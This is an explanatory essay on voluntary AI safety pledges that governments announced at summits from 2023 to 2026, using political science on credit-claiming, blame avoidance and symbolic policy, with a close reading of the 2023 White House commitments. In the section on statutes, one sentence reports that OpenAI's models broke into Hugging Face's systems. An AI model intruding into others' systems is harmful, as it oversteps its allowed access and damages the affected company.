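# Company AI Safety Pledges as Summit Deliverables and Sources of Political Credit

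## What company safety pledges are and where governments have announced them

A company AI safety pledge is a public promise by an AI company about its own conduct, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Governments have announced such promises at summits and official meetings since 2023. On 29 September 2026, for instance, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed a short accord on the safety of their most advanced models. He called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". After a closed lunch with technology executives at the White House that day, he took questions while they stood behind him, according to *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

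Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, was also on the driveway. The president could have asked Congress for a law, but he announced a promise that nobody can enforce.

Political scientists would say that politicians seek company pledges because they can take credit for them quickly and easily. Another explanation is that laws take years and officials want some protection in the meantime. President Biden's staff explained their own pledges this way. In the July 2023 fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, they promised that an executive order and bipartisan legislation would follow, and in September the White House called a second round of pledges "an important bridge to government action". This explanation fits the 2026 accord less well. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball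 described the accord as a stopgap to federal legislation but noted in the same sentence that Trump opposes such legislation, so it is unclear what would replace the accord. Both explanations can apply to the same official at the same time.

### The vocabulary

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, so a model that counted as frontier in July 2023 is far behind today's. Not every company that signs a pledge builds such models. Adobe and Salesforce signed in September 2023, as did Nvidia, which mainly makes chips and signed again in 2026.

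A safety framework is a company's published document on how it measures severe risks from its models, such as help with making a biological weapon, and what it will do about them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, are early examples. Frameworks are easy to confuse with pledges because companies pledged at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish frameworks. A company can write and revise its framework alone, whereas it makes a pledge in front of a host and an audience.

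The host is the government or other convenor that calls the meeting and announces its results. The definition includes other convenors mostly because of King Charles, who brought AI companies together in September 2026 at Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland. He runs no ministry and can't propose a bill, but he can get people to attend a meeting. In an Associated Press report, published by The New Indian Express as *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI attributed this partly to the glamour of royalty.

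A deliverable is a result prepared so that the host can announce it at a summit or official meeting. In September 2023, for example, the Biden administration said that it was convening eight companies at the White House "to announce that the Administration has secured" their commitments. The companies had therefore agreed before the meeting began.

### Pledges, declarations, orders, statutes and codes

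Several kinds of document are issued at these meetings or signed around them, and news reports can make them sound alike. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whom each one binds, who checks compliance, and what happens to someone who ignores it.

A company pledge binds only the companies that sign it, and only through their reputations. Under the 2026 accord, each company agrees to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, which reports to a committee of that company's own board, according to the Indian news agency ANI in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The company chooses the auditor or evaluator, and the accord's four "layers" of control do not require the company to show the findings to a regulator. Duball reported that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism.

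In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has pursued firms for breaking promises in their own privacy policies. It might be able to bring a similar case over a broken safety pledge, but it would have to prove deception, because breaking a pledge carries no penalty in itself. Duball noticed that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of frontier models.

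A declaration between states binds governments, usually only politically. More than 80 governments, including those of the United States and China, have signed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact of February 2026, which MeriTalk described as non-binding. OpenAI could disregard all of it without breaking a promise, because the company made no commitment in it. If anyone checks compliance, it is the other governments at the next summit.

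The Paris Call of November 2026 is hard to classify because governments and companies signed the same text. In the version published on Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), policy makers promise safe channels for whistleblowers, and developers promise to disclose known risks and build mechanisms for shutting their models down. Only the developers' statements can be company pledges, and some of these are not promises. Developers "commit" to the shutdown mechanisms but only "acknowledge" the risk that people will strip the safeguards out of a model. Other sentences have "we" as their subject, which leaves it unclear who is promising what. "We commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" could mean that the Dutch government will enforce standards or that Mistral, the French developer, will obey them.

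An executive order is a president's written instruction to the federal government. It binds officials, who answer to the president for carrying it out, and the next president can revoke it. It applies to companies only where a statute gives the president some power over them. Biden's order of October 2023, for example, used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to demand reports from developers of very large models. Trump signed an order on 29 September, the same day as the accord. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump also called on Congress to write the new term into law. Unlike the order, the accord's commitments on the safety of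 frontier models are not binding.

A statute binds everyone within its scope, including companies that would never have signed a pledge. Regulators and prosecutors can take violators to court, and some statutes also let the people harmed sue. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, a legal advocacy group and a law firm brought a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco. Duball reported that they alleged a breach of California's computer fraud statute.

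A code of practice backed by law falls between a pledge and a statute, and people mistake it for a pledge because signing is optional. The main example is the European Union's code for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. A developer may refuse to sign, as Meta did, but the EU's AI Act still applies to it. A company that signs can use the code as a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

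The same promise can move from a pledge to a code to a law. At Seoul in 2024, companies pledged to publish safety frameworks. Under the EU code of 2025, signatories are asked to adopt one and give it to the AI Office. Later that year, California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The documents companies have to write are fairly similar in all three cases, but the consequences of not writing them are very different.

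### How officials prepare a summit

AI summits follow the working method of older diplomacy, mainly that of the G7 and G20. Each leader names a senior official, called a "sherpa", to negotiate for them. The host's officials circulate a draft months ahead, other governments propose changes, and negotiators put square brackets around wording that has not been agreed. They then work through the brackets by trading one phrase for another or finding vaguer wording that everyone can accept. Leaders attend for a day or two at the end to give speeches and hold a few private conversations, and they rarely draft anything.

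A company pledge is negotiated in parallel and takes fewer steps. The host's officials discuss a draft with the companies' policy staff, who can ask for a softer verb or decline to sign. No parliament votes on it, and a company that stays away doesn't block the others. This is convenient for the host, which needs results to announce on the day, whatever state the talks have reached. The date was fixed long ago, and moving it would be embarrassing.

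Some of this shows in the public record. Before its announcement of September 2023 the Biden administration consulted 20 governments, from Australia to the United Kingdom. The Dumfries House Principles took from mid-September to 4 December 2026, through what the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) called "further confidential discussions". (Ditchley is a British charity that hosts private policy conferences, and it ran the talks.)

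President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 people on 9 November, in Paris and by video, and the Élysée published the agreed text that evening as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The text says that "Today's discussions have highlighted three fundamental areas of consensus." Officials almost certainly wrote that sentence before the discussions took place, because a document this long, with this many parties, takes more than a few hours to draft and clear. They may not have quite finished, since the signatories seem to have announced the text in two versions. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) refers to the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management", while the French and Dutch versions add "verification". The addition matters because the question of who verifies is a large part of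 what separates a pledge from a law.

### The announcements from 2023 to 2026

Hosts announced company promises on at least nine occasions between July 2023 and December 2026.

| Date | Host | Who promised | Subject of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House (Biden) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Testing before release, security, marking of AI-generated content |
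| September 2023 | White House (Biden) | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Testing before release, security, marking of AI-generated content, public reports on capabilities and limits |
| November 2023, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | Frontier developers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Cooperation with governments on testing new models before and after release |
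| May 2024, Seoul | South Korea and United Kingdom | 16 companies at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and Zhipu AI | Publication of safety frameworks for severe risks |
| February 2025, Paris | France, with India as co-chair | Technology companies in a coalition that also included states and international bodies | The environmental impact of AI |
| February 2026, New Delhi | India | Foreign and Indian AI developers | Sharing of anonymised data on how people use AI; testing of models in more languages |
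| September 2026 | White House (Trump) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, outside audits, oversight by company boards |
| November 2026, Paris Call | France | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia; Sakana AI on the first list only | Disclosure of risks, outside evaluation, shutdown mechanisms |
| December 2026, Dumfries House Principles | King Charles, with the Ditchley Foundation | Contributors from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others; no list of signatories | Human accountability, prudence at the frontier, fair sharing of benefits |

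Hosts let companies join some pledges after announcing them, so the number of participating companies depends on the date. The British government published the Seoul pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 21 May 2024 and was still adding organisations on 7 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit opened.

The list of Paris Call signatories changed overnight. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, which matches the Canadian list. The Dutch government's list of 10 November has nine countries, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added, and nine companies, with the Japanese developer Sakana AI missing. The Dutch government gave no reason there for the omission, which could be a withdrawal or a clerical error. Google and Meta, which had signed Trump's accord six weeks earlier, did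 not sign in Paris. Neither did the United States, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

The Dumfries House Principles are the least certain case, because sources disagree about whether the companies signed them. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, followed the BBC in calling the companies signatories, but Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reported that the principles carry no list of signatories. The Ditchley Foundation spoke only of people "who have contributed to the development of the Principles", and the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), also said that the companies helped to develop them. George Osborne, who heads OpenAI's work with governments, said at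 the launch that "we welcome" the principles. Neither helping to write the principles nor welcoming them commits a company to following them.

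## Why officials seek credit, avoid blame and adopt symbolic policies

Governments have been announcing unenforceable company promises for more than three years, under leaders who disagree about almost everything else in AI policy. The main works of political science that help explain this date largely from 1964 to 1990 and concern dams, electricity prices and the United States Congress. Their arguments need some adjusting before they apply to a president announcing pledges alongside six technology executives.

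### Whether announcing a pledge is credit-claiming

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the American political scientist David Mayhew described three activities that members of Congress use to seek re-election.

Advertising means making one's name known and liked while saying little about any issue. Members mailed baby-care booklets to their constituents, and Daniel Flood of Pennsylvania was known for turning up uninvited at wedding anniversaries. Position-taking means publicly stating a judgement on something people care about, for example that a war should end. In doing so, the politician is "a speaker rather than a doer". Credit-claiming means acting to make people believe that the politician personally got the government, or some part of it, to do something they want.

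Read strictly, that last definition excludes company pledges, because a company such as Anthropic or Google tests the model and pays for the testing. The host government can only claim that it got the company to make a promise. But Mayhew's reasoning doesn't really depend on who acts. Voters who believe that a politician can make pleasing things happen will want to keep that politician in office, and it shouldn't matter to them whether a ministry or a company does those things. The Biden administration wrote in 2023 that it "has secured" the companies' commitments, which presents officials as the cause of what the companies do. It seems reasonable to stretch the definition and call this credit-claiming.

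The pledges also involve a good deal of position-taking. When Trump called the 2026 accord "morally binding", he was giving an opinion of it. A leader who hosts a ceremony about AI safety also tells voters that he takes the issue seriously, whether or not the companies later act. Mayhew observed that members of Congress can shade their speeches to suit the audience, but "it is on roll calls that the crunch comes", because there they have to leave a record. A pledge needs no roll call, so nobody in the president's party has to go on record for or against regulating AI.

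Mayhew doubted that ordinary members of Congress could get much credit for large achievements. If a congressman says he is responsible for curbing inflation, hardly anyone will believe him, because hundreds of colleagues were also involved and voters cannot easily find out who did what. Credit is easier to get for what Mayhew called particularised benefits, such as dams, which go to a specific person, group or place and which the politician seems to have handed out personally. Members sometimes got credit for dams they had done nothing to build. A Republican on the House Public Works Committee explained that "if your name is associated with it, you get all the credit".

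A company pledge resembles both the inflation bill and the dam. Its benefit, if there is one, is fewer AI accidents, and it goes to everybody. But the host delivers it like a dam, at a single event with named participants, where anyone can see who called the meeting. Heads of government also don't have to share credit with hundreds of colleagues. Mayhew remarked that the search for credit would be simple if there were one congressman instead of 535, and a president is in that position. Speaker Johnson, who was merely present on the White House driveway in September 2026, could claim less credit.

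Officials can have reason to claim credit even if voters don't reward them for it. Mayhew thought it extremely hard to tell how much such benefits counted at the polls, but he doubted that any congressman could safely wait to find out. Officials may therefore seek credit they never receive, and a finding that voters ignore AI pledges wouldn't show that summit hosts expected this. The intended audience may not be voters. Mayhew allowed for claims made to small audiences, such as an interest group or the *New York Times*, that have the means to find out who did what. For an AI summit, that audience would include other governments, investors and organisations that campaign on AI risk.

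### Effects that voters can see and trace

R. Douglas Arnold, in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), asked when voters can connect a policy's effect with the politician behind it. Paul Pierson, in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), sets out Arnold's argument as two conditions. The first is visibility, which means that people notice an outcome. The second is traceability, which means that they can link the outcome to a government action and the action to a particular person. Each additional step between the policy and the outcome makes the link harder to see. A steel producer knows what a tariff does for his profits, but a shopper who dislikes the price of a washing machine seldom blames trade policy. Politicians would like few steps between their policies and the benefits, and many between their policies and the costs.

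An AI safety pledge has a terrible causal chain. Suppose that a company promises to test its next model for help with making biological weapons. It runs the tests, finds a problem and fixes it, and an attack that would have happened does not happen. The voter at the end of all this observes nothing whatever. So the pledge fails the visibility condition even when it works perfectly. (A statute on the same subject would have the same trouble, as would a flood barrier in a dry decade.)

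A politician who wants credit for safety therefore needs to show voters something else, and a ceremony will do. The causal chain is short because the leader invited the companies, and they came and signed. Voters watching the evening news can trace the promise to him, although they can't trace any safety to him. Pierson describes NASA making a comparable choice when it sent astronauts up in the space shuttle instead of relying on uncrewed craft. The crews drew public attention to each flight, as the agency's supporters had hoped, but they also drew attention to the loss of *Challenger*.

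Hosts have another reason to appear in person, because people may not credit the government for a benefit that a private company delivers. The best evidence comes from Hamel's *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, which compares two New Deal job programmes of the 1930s that differed mainly in who employed people. The Works Progress Administration hired and paid workers itself, and it increased support for the Democratic Party, which had created it. The Public Works Administration subsidised jobs in private firms and had no discernible effect on voting. People notice a wage much more easily than a company's internal testing, so if subsidised wages won the Democrats no discernible support, such testing is unlikely to win a president any unless he keeps reminding people of his part in it.

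Politicians may worry more than voters do about whether a policy's effects can be traced to individual legislators. The theory in *The Logic of Congressional Action* received surprisingly little direct testing, but *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* reported two survey experiments on it. Political elites responded to traceability, while prospective voters were indifferent.

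### Why a broken promise can be useful to an official

Mayhew described politicians as seeking credit. R. Kent Weaver of the Brookings Institution argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that they care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward questions off the agenda, pass decisions to somebody else, find a scapegoat or switch to the popular side. They also like automatic arrangements, such as pensions that rise with prices, because no minister then has to choose the figure.

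Suppose an official thinks a serious AI accident is possible in the next few years, such as someone using a model to shut down a hospital's computers. If it happens and he has done nothing, opponents will ask why he ignored the warnings. If he has passed a statute, they will ask why his regulator missed the problem, and whether he weakened the law or failed to hire enough inspectors. The statute will also hurt him politically long before any accident, because companies know exactly what compliance costs them and whom to complain about.

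A pledge leaves an official better placed to avoid blame. He can point to the companies' signatures as evidence that he acted. If investigators discover that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, he can join the public in blaming the company for breaking its word. The companies also can't easily criticize him for imposing terms they agreed to.

This protection works only if the company broke its promise. If the company kept its promise and the accident happened anyway, people would ask why the official had accepted such a weak one. This gives the official some reason to want broad wording, since it is easy to accuse a company of falling short of "rigorous" testing. The risk of such accusations is presumably one reason the company's lawyers ask for softer verbs.

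Blaming the company could also backfire politically. Miller and Reeves, in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, found that after a crisis leaders did better by accepting responsibility than by deflecting it, because citizens then thought more highly of their leadership. Still, an official choosing between a pledge and a law may not know of that result, or may not want to rely on it when his own job is at stake. The larger danger for him is probably that, after being photographed with six chief executives and praising their sense of duty, he will find it awkward to distance himself from them a year later.

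Mayhew and Weaver disagree about whether officials care more about claiming credit or avoiding blame, but a pledge helps a summit host do both. The balance between the two motives can shift over time. *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame* combines them to explain American asbestos policy from the 1920s to the 1980s. Over those decades, asbestos went from a prized fireproofing material to the subject of mass lawsuits, and politicians who had once had reason to associate themselves with it began to have reason to avoid it. Leaders still want to be seen with AI developers. A bad enough accident would change that quickly, and leaders would then value the pledges mainly as proof that the companies, rather than they themselves, had made a promise.

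### Reassurance for the public and benefits for the organised

*The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), by the American political scientist Murray Edelman, contrasts small organised groups with the large unorganised public. The organised groups have precise information and want specific, tangible things, while the public has vague information and responds to signs that somebody has a threat under control. The economist Arnold Kling, who quotes the book at length in Econlib's *a must read* (2010), calls them insiders and outsiders. Edelman argued that antitrust law and utility regulation benefit most voters largely by reassuring them, and that once the public feels reassured, the organised groups can take more than they otherwise could. He also claimed that the provisions of a law that matter least to who gets what receive the most publicity, and those that matter most receive the least. Anyone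 can check this claim against a particular law.

*The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, a later paper by Edelman (1973), contains his clearest example. If electricity companies could raise their prices whenever they liked, customers would protest and demand public ownership or strict controls. When a state commission approves the same increases, few people object in public. Edelman thought this happened where an issue was ambiguous and many people were anxious about it, because anxious people want to believe that a publicised measure works. AI safety fits that description well, because hardly anyone can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, and people who worry about it have few ways of finding out.

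The companies are plausible insiders too, because there are few of them, they employ policy staff, and they know better than any official what a given test would cost. Their tangible benefits are harder to identify than an electricity company's. The 2026 accord lets them choose their own auditors, and they had lunch with the president. Whether they also face fewer laws depends partly on the regulatory threat, which is how likely companies think binding rules are if they do not act voluntarily.

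Edelman's argument is hard to apply to pledges, though. His commissions had staff, hearings and the power to refuse a price increase. If even they mostly supplied reassurance, a pledge with none of those things might supply nothing else, or it might be too weak to reassure anybody. Edelman's article *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) offers a way to find out. He preferred the word "quiescence" to "apathy" because quiescence can be observed, while apathy is a state of mind. The ceremony has not produced quiescence if the people who were demanding an AI law keep demanding it just as loudly afterwards.

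Edelman wrote that "the most powerful political symbols are disseminated by those who believe in them themselves", so he did not assume that officials were lying. Jens Newig, a German researcher on environmental governance, extended the point to the public in *Symbolic Environmental Legislation and Societal Self-Deception* (2007), arguing that citizens may be quite ready to let themselves be deceived.

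Newig's two cases are German air-pollution rules. The 1983 Ordinance on Large Combustion Plants, which he treats as non-symbolic, set emission limits for power stations and forced operators to install expensive cleaning equipment. The 1995 Summer Smog Act, which he treats as symbolic, provided for driving bans on high-ozone days but exempted cars with catalytic converters and many kinds of journey. Drivers might have liked the law because it promised cleaner air and let most of them keep driving.

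Newig's distinction between a measure's political effectiveness and its practical effectiveness is useful for AI. A symbolic policy is a measure whose political effect is large compared with its effect on the problem it names. Researchers can apply this definition without knowing a minister's motives. For an ozone policy, they can compare press coverage and opinion polls with ozone readings. A measure may be both popular and effective, so publicity alone is not evidence against it. AI has no equivalent of an ozone reading, so researchers have to rely on proxies, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether the results changed a decision about releasing a model.

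### Objections to calling a policy symbolic

People tend to call policies "symbolic" when they already dislike them. Kling did this in his own post in 2010, when he wrote that Elizabeth Warren, who was then setting up a new American agency to protect borrowers, provided symbolic reassurance while the bankers kept the real resources. The agency had no results to measure yet. One reader replied that whatever Kling didn't believe in "is just a symbol, how convenient". Another asked why financial firms were fighting Warren if her agency was going to be harmless. By its own count, the agency later obtained about $20 billion in refunds and other relief for consumers. Banks may have prospered as well, so Edelman could still be right about the general pattern.

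The question about the financial firms is also worth asking about AI companies. If a promise would burden them, some would probably resist it. When every company present signs with little complaint, the promise may be empty, it may describe what they were already doing, or the host may have invited only companies willing to sign.

Nobody can observe motives directly. An official who wants a pledge for the photograph will not write that down, and official fact sheets are written for publication. The two motives can also produce the same act. Even claiming credit is poor evidence that an official does little. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025) finds that American legislators who claim credit more often are more effective, although few voters notice the claims.

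Symbolic commitments may also come to matter in practice. *Symbolic Environmental Politics* argues that symbols are an indispensable part of all political communication, so finding one in a policy proves very little. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is the usual example of words that governments came to regret. The Soviet Union and its allies signed its human rights passages knowing that the document was not legally binding. Within two years, dissidents in Moscow and Prague had organised around those passages and were asking their governments to honour them. People could use an AI pledge in similar ways. A journalist can ask a company for the test results it promised, an engineer can quote the pledge to a manager, and a legislator can copy it into a bill and ask why the company objects to doing what it has already promised.

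Someone has to enforce such expectations. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and found that companies that had committed to self-regulation were more likely to follow through where regulators monitored them heavily. This supports the view that symbolic commitments can become binding, but it also suggests that they do so mainly when an official with legal powers is already paying attention.

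### The stopgap explanation at its strongest

According to the stopgap explanation, officials use pledges because they want early protection while law is being prepared. This is a better argument than critics suggest, since they tend to treat it as an excuse.

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, several companies were training successors. No federal statute required developers to test such models for dangerous abilities before selling access to them. A White House official could support a bill, but only a promise from the companies could affect the models due in the next few months. Even an official who cared only about safety and ignored opinion polls would have taken the promise, because it required very little of the government and might get some companies to do tests they would otherwise have skipped. Anyone who thinks the pledge was a mere show ought to explain what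 a sincere official should have done that summer instead.

Another reason to begin with pledges is that officials may not yet know what to require. In 2023 nobody had a settled method for measuring whether a model could help make a weapon, and a statute written then could have locked in a bad test for years. Under a pledge, companies try different methods, officials watch, and legislators later copy whatever seems to work. Safety frameworks followed roughly this path, from company pledges at the Seoul summit to a California statute.

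The ceremony can also serve officials who sincerely want a pledge kept. A company that breaks a pledge loses only its reputation, so a private promise would have almost no force. An official who wanted the promise kept would want cameras, chief executives in person, and perhaps solemn language. Publicity is therefore to be expected whether officials want credit or want the pledge kept, even though it looks like the most obvious sign of credit-claiming.

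Voluntary measures have also led to enforceable rules before. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following year to discuss safeguards. These voluntary measures were a stopgap until 1976, when the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that bound the laboratories it funded. The comparison is slightly generous to AI pledges, since the biologists depended on the Institutes for grants and no agency has similar leverage over OpenAI or Google.

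The explanation implies that law really is being prepared. Biden's record on this is mixed. He issued an executive order in October 2023, about three months after the first pledges and much as his staff had said he would, but Congress did not pass the bipartisan legislation. That alone doesn't show bad faith, because Congress can refuse what a president sincerely wants. It is fairer to judge officials by the steps they control, such as sending Congress a draft or asking for money in the budget. Trump's accord is harder to explain this way, given his opposition to federal legislation.

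### Four observable differences

Most politicians who announce pledges probably want both some protection from AI's risks and some praise, so no evidence will neatly separate the sincere from the cynical. But the two motives sometimes favor different details in a pledge, and an outsider can then see which motive prevailed.

**Timing.** If officials mainly want credit, pledges should cluster just before summits and elections. If they mainly want early protection, pledges should appear when a company is about to release a more capable model or a test has revealed a new danger. Timing near a summit is weak evidence of credit-seeking, because a fixed date also makes sincere officials finish their work. Timing near an election is stronger evidence, because a campaign doesn't make a model more dangerous. Trump announced his accord on 29 September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections. But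 Biden announced his first pledges more than fifteen months before the next federal general election, and King Charles doesn't stand for election. A single well-timed announcement could easily be a coincidence, so the pattern across many announcements matters more.

Officials who want credit gain from describing a pledge as stronger than it is, because few voters will read it. But if they are preparing a law, they have a reason to be accurate, since people who believe the problem is solved will not press Congress to act. Exaggeration should be judged by comparing the text with the host's own description of it, because journalists write their own headlines. Trump said that his accord was "almost like a constitution", but its safety commitments carry no penalty. The Biden administration put the word "voluntary" in the title of its July 2023 fact sheet, which described the pledges much more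 accurately. Heavy publicity alone is not evidence of exaggeration, because a pledge needs publicity to work.

**Old promises announced as new.** A host short of results can present something that companies have already promised, or already do, as a new achievement. A repeated commitment can still be new to the companies making it, as when eight companies made much the same commitments in September 2023 that seven others had made in July. Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety frameworks, so the promise at Seoul to publish one required less of them than of a company that had none. To tell whether a host is repackaging old promises, one has to compare the earlier and later documents and look for added deadlines, numbers or duties. If the stopgap explanation is right, the wording should become more exact over time as officials learn what to ask for, whereas a host who only needs an announcement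 can reuse the old wording under a new title.

**Money and a duty to check** are probably the most informative of the four, because the host has to pay for them and gets little attention in return. Hardly any voter will notice that an agency has hired thirty engineers to read test reports. An official who only wants credit can therefore stop once the publicity ends, while one who wants protection has to give somebody a budget, access to the models and a deadline for reporting. Edelman observed something similar about pollution laws, which reassured people although it was usually unclear whether they provided "the money or the will" for enforcement. But the electricity commissions he described had money and a duty and, in his view, still served the companies. So a funded inspector doesn't prove that a pledge is more than a symbol, but it is hard to see how a pledge could offer much early protection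 without one. The 2026 accord does poorly on this point, since its outside auditors answer to the companies' own boards.

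## Why a pledge can be announced before a law can be passed

President Biden's staff secured a pledge from seven companies eleven weeks after a meeting with four chief executives. Congress passed no law on the safety of frontier models in the remaining eighteen months of his term. The case shows unusually clearly how a government saves time by seeking a promise instead of a law, because both versions of the pledge, the fact sheets and the president's remarks survive, and his aides talked to reporters throughout.

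### From a meeting in May to two announcements

The talks began in April 2023, when Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met technology executives about the security risks of their new tools. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, she urged them to consider watermarking, which puts a mark in a picture or recording so that software can detect that an AI made it.

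On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other officials met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The officials included the national security adviser, the commerce secretary and Mike Donilon, Biden's long-standing political strategist, and Biden himself dropped by. According to the White House (2023), the meeting covered openness about AI systems, ways of testing whether the systems are safe, and protection against attackers. The July pledge included all three topics, but in May the executives promised only to keep talking.

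By 9 June the drafting was under way. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told Pod Save America, a podcast presented by former aides to President Obama, that companies were "stepping forward with commitments that we're working on right now". The administration had taken the voluntary route partly out of concern that regulation would move too slowly, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023). This is better evidence for the stopgap explanation than the later fact sheets are, because officials did not yet have an announcement to defend. (They did have one to advertise, and the podcast's listeners lean heavily Democratic.)

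At the ceremony on 21 July, Biden spoke for six minutes, according to the times printed in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He called the commitments "real" and "concrete", and added that managing the risk would "require some new laws, regulations, and oversight".

Zients and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, led the second announcement on 12 September, with eight more companies. The White House did not list the president among the hosts. An administration that wanted only publicity would have had little reason to hold this event. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

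### The eight commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full July text. In the first and most substantial commitment, companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. They would pay particular attention to help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, to hacking, to what a model can do with access to other tools, to whether it can copy itself, and to bias. In the second, they promised to "work toward" sharing information about risks with each other and with governments, through a forum they could join or set up.

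The third and fourth commitments concern security. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model. Companies promised to give access to the weights only to employees who need it, and to run a programme to detect disloyal insiders. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws.

The remaining four come under the heading of trust. Companies would develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated sound and pictures. They would publish a report on every significant new model, covering its abilities, limits and safety test results. They would "prioritize" research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Finally, they would build advanced AI to help with problems like cancer and climate change, which they presumably already planned to do.

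Outsiders can check the promise to publish reports more easily than the rest, since they can see whether a report exists. None of the eight promises obliges a company to hold back a model that does badly in testing. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) pointed out that companies had to report risks such as bias but not eliminate them. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted that the companies had also left open how to decide whether to give a model's weights away. The companies disagreed sharply on this. Meta had released its Llama 2 model for anyone to download three days before the ceremony. In the July fact sheet, the companies agree that weights should be released "only when intended", a condition that Meta's deliberate release met.

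### Which models the promises covered

Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models that a new one had to surpass. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank on national security, warned that this left out every model no more capable than GPT-4, and apparently narrower systems too. The promise to test therefore covered no product available on the day of the announcement.

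The meaning of "current" is also unclear. If it refers to July 2023, the promises came to cover a great many models within a year or two. If the frontier moves with each release, a company that stays slightly behind the leader might never release a model the promises cover. The list of named models favours the first reading, but a company's lawyer could argue for the second.

In September the White House changed the limit to models more powerful than the most advanced one made by "the company making the commitment". It very likely did so because new participants such as Adobe and Salesforce weren't about to overtake GPT-4, so they would have promised very little under the July wording. Under the new wording, an Adobe image generator counts if it is more powerful than Adobe's previous best, even if OpenAI's is better still. The new limit works less well for a company that makes no models,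 because it has no existing model to use as a baseline. Wang and colleagues raised a related objection, that some companies had promised to guard model weights even though they largely don't develop models.

The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), also contains new qualifications. Companies would look at the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". They would share information in ways consistent with privacy laws and their contracts. The introduction adds that different companies have different responsibilities.

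In seven weeks, the wording became broader in one respect and softer in several others, and it gained no deadline or number. Under the stopgap explanation, we would expect it to become more precise, although seven weeks is a short time to learn anything.

### What officials claimed and what companies already did

The White House claimed to have "secured" the commitments, but it also wrote in both fact sheets that the companies "have chosen to undertake" them. Both can be true after a negotiation, but the first phrase credits the White House and the second credits the companies.

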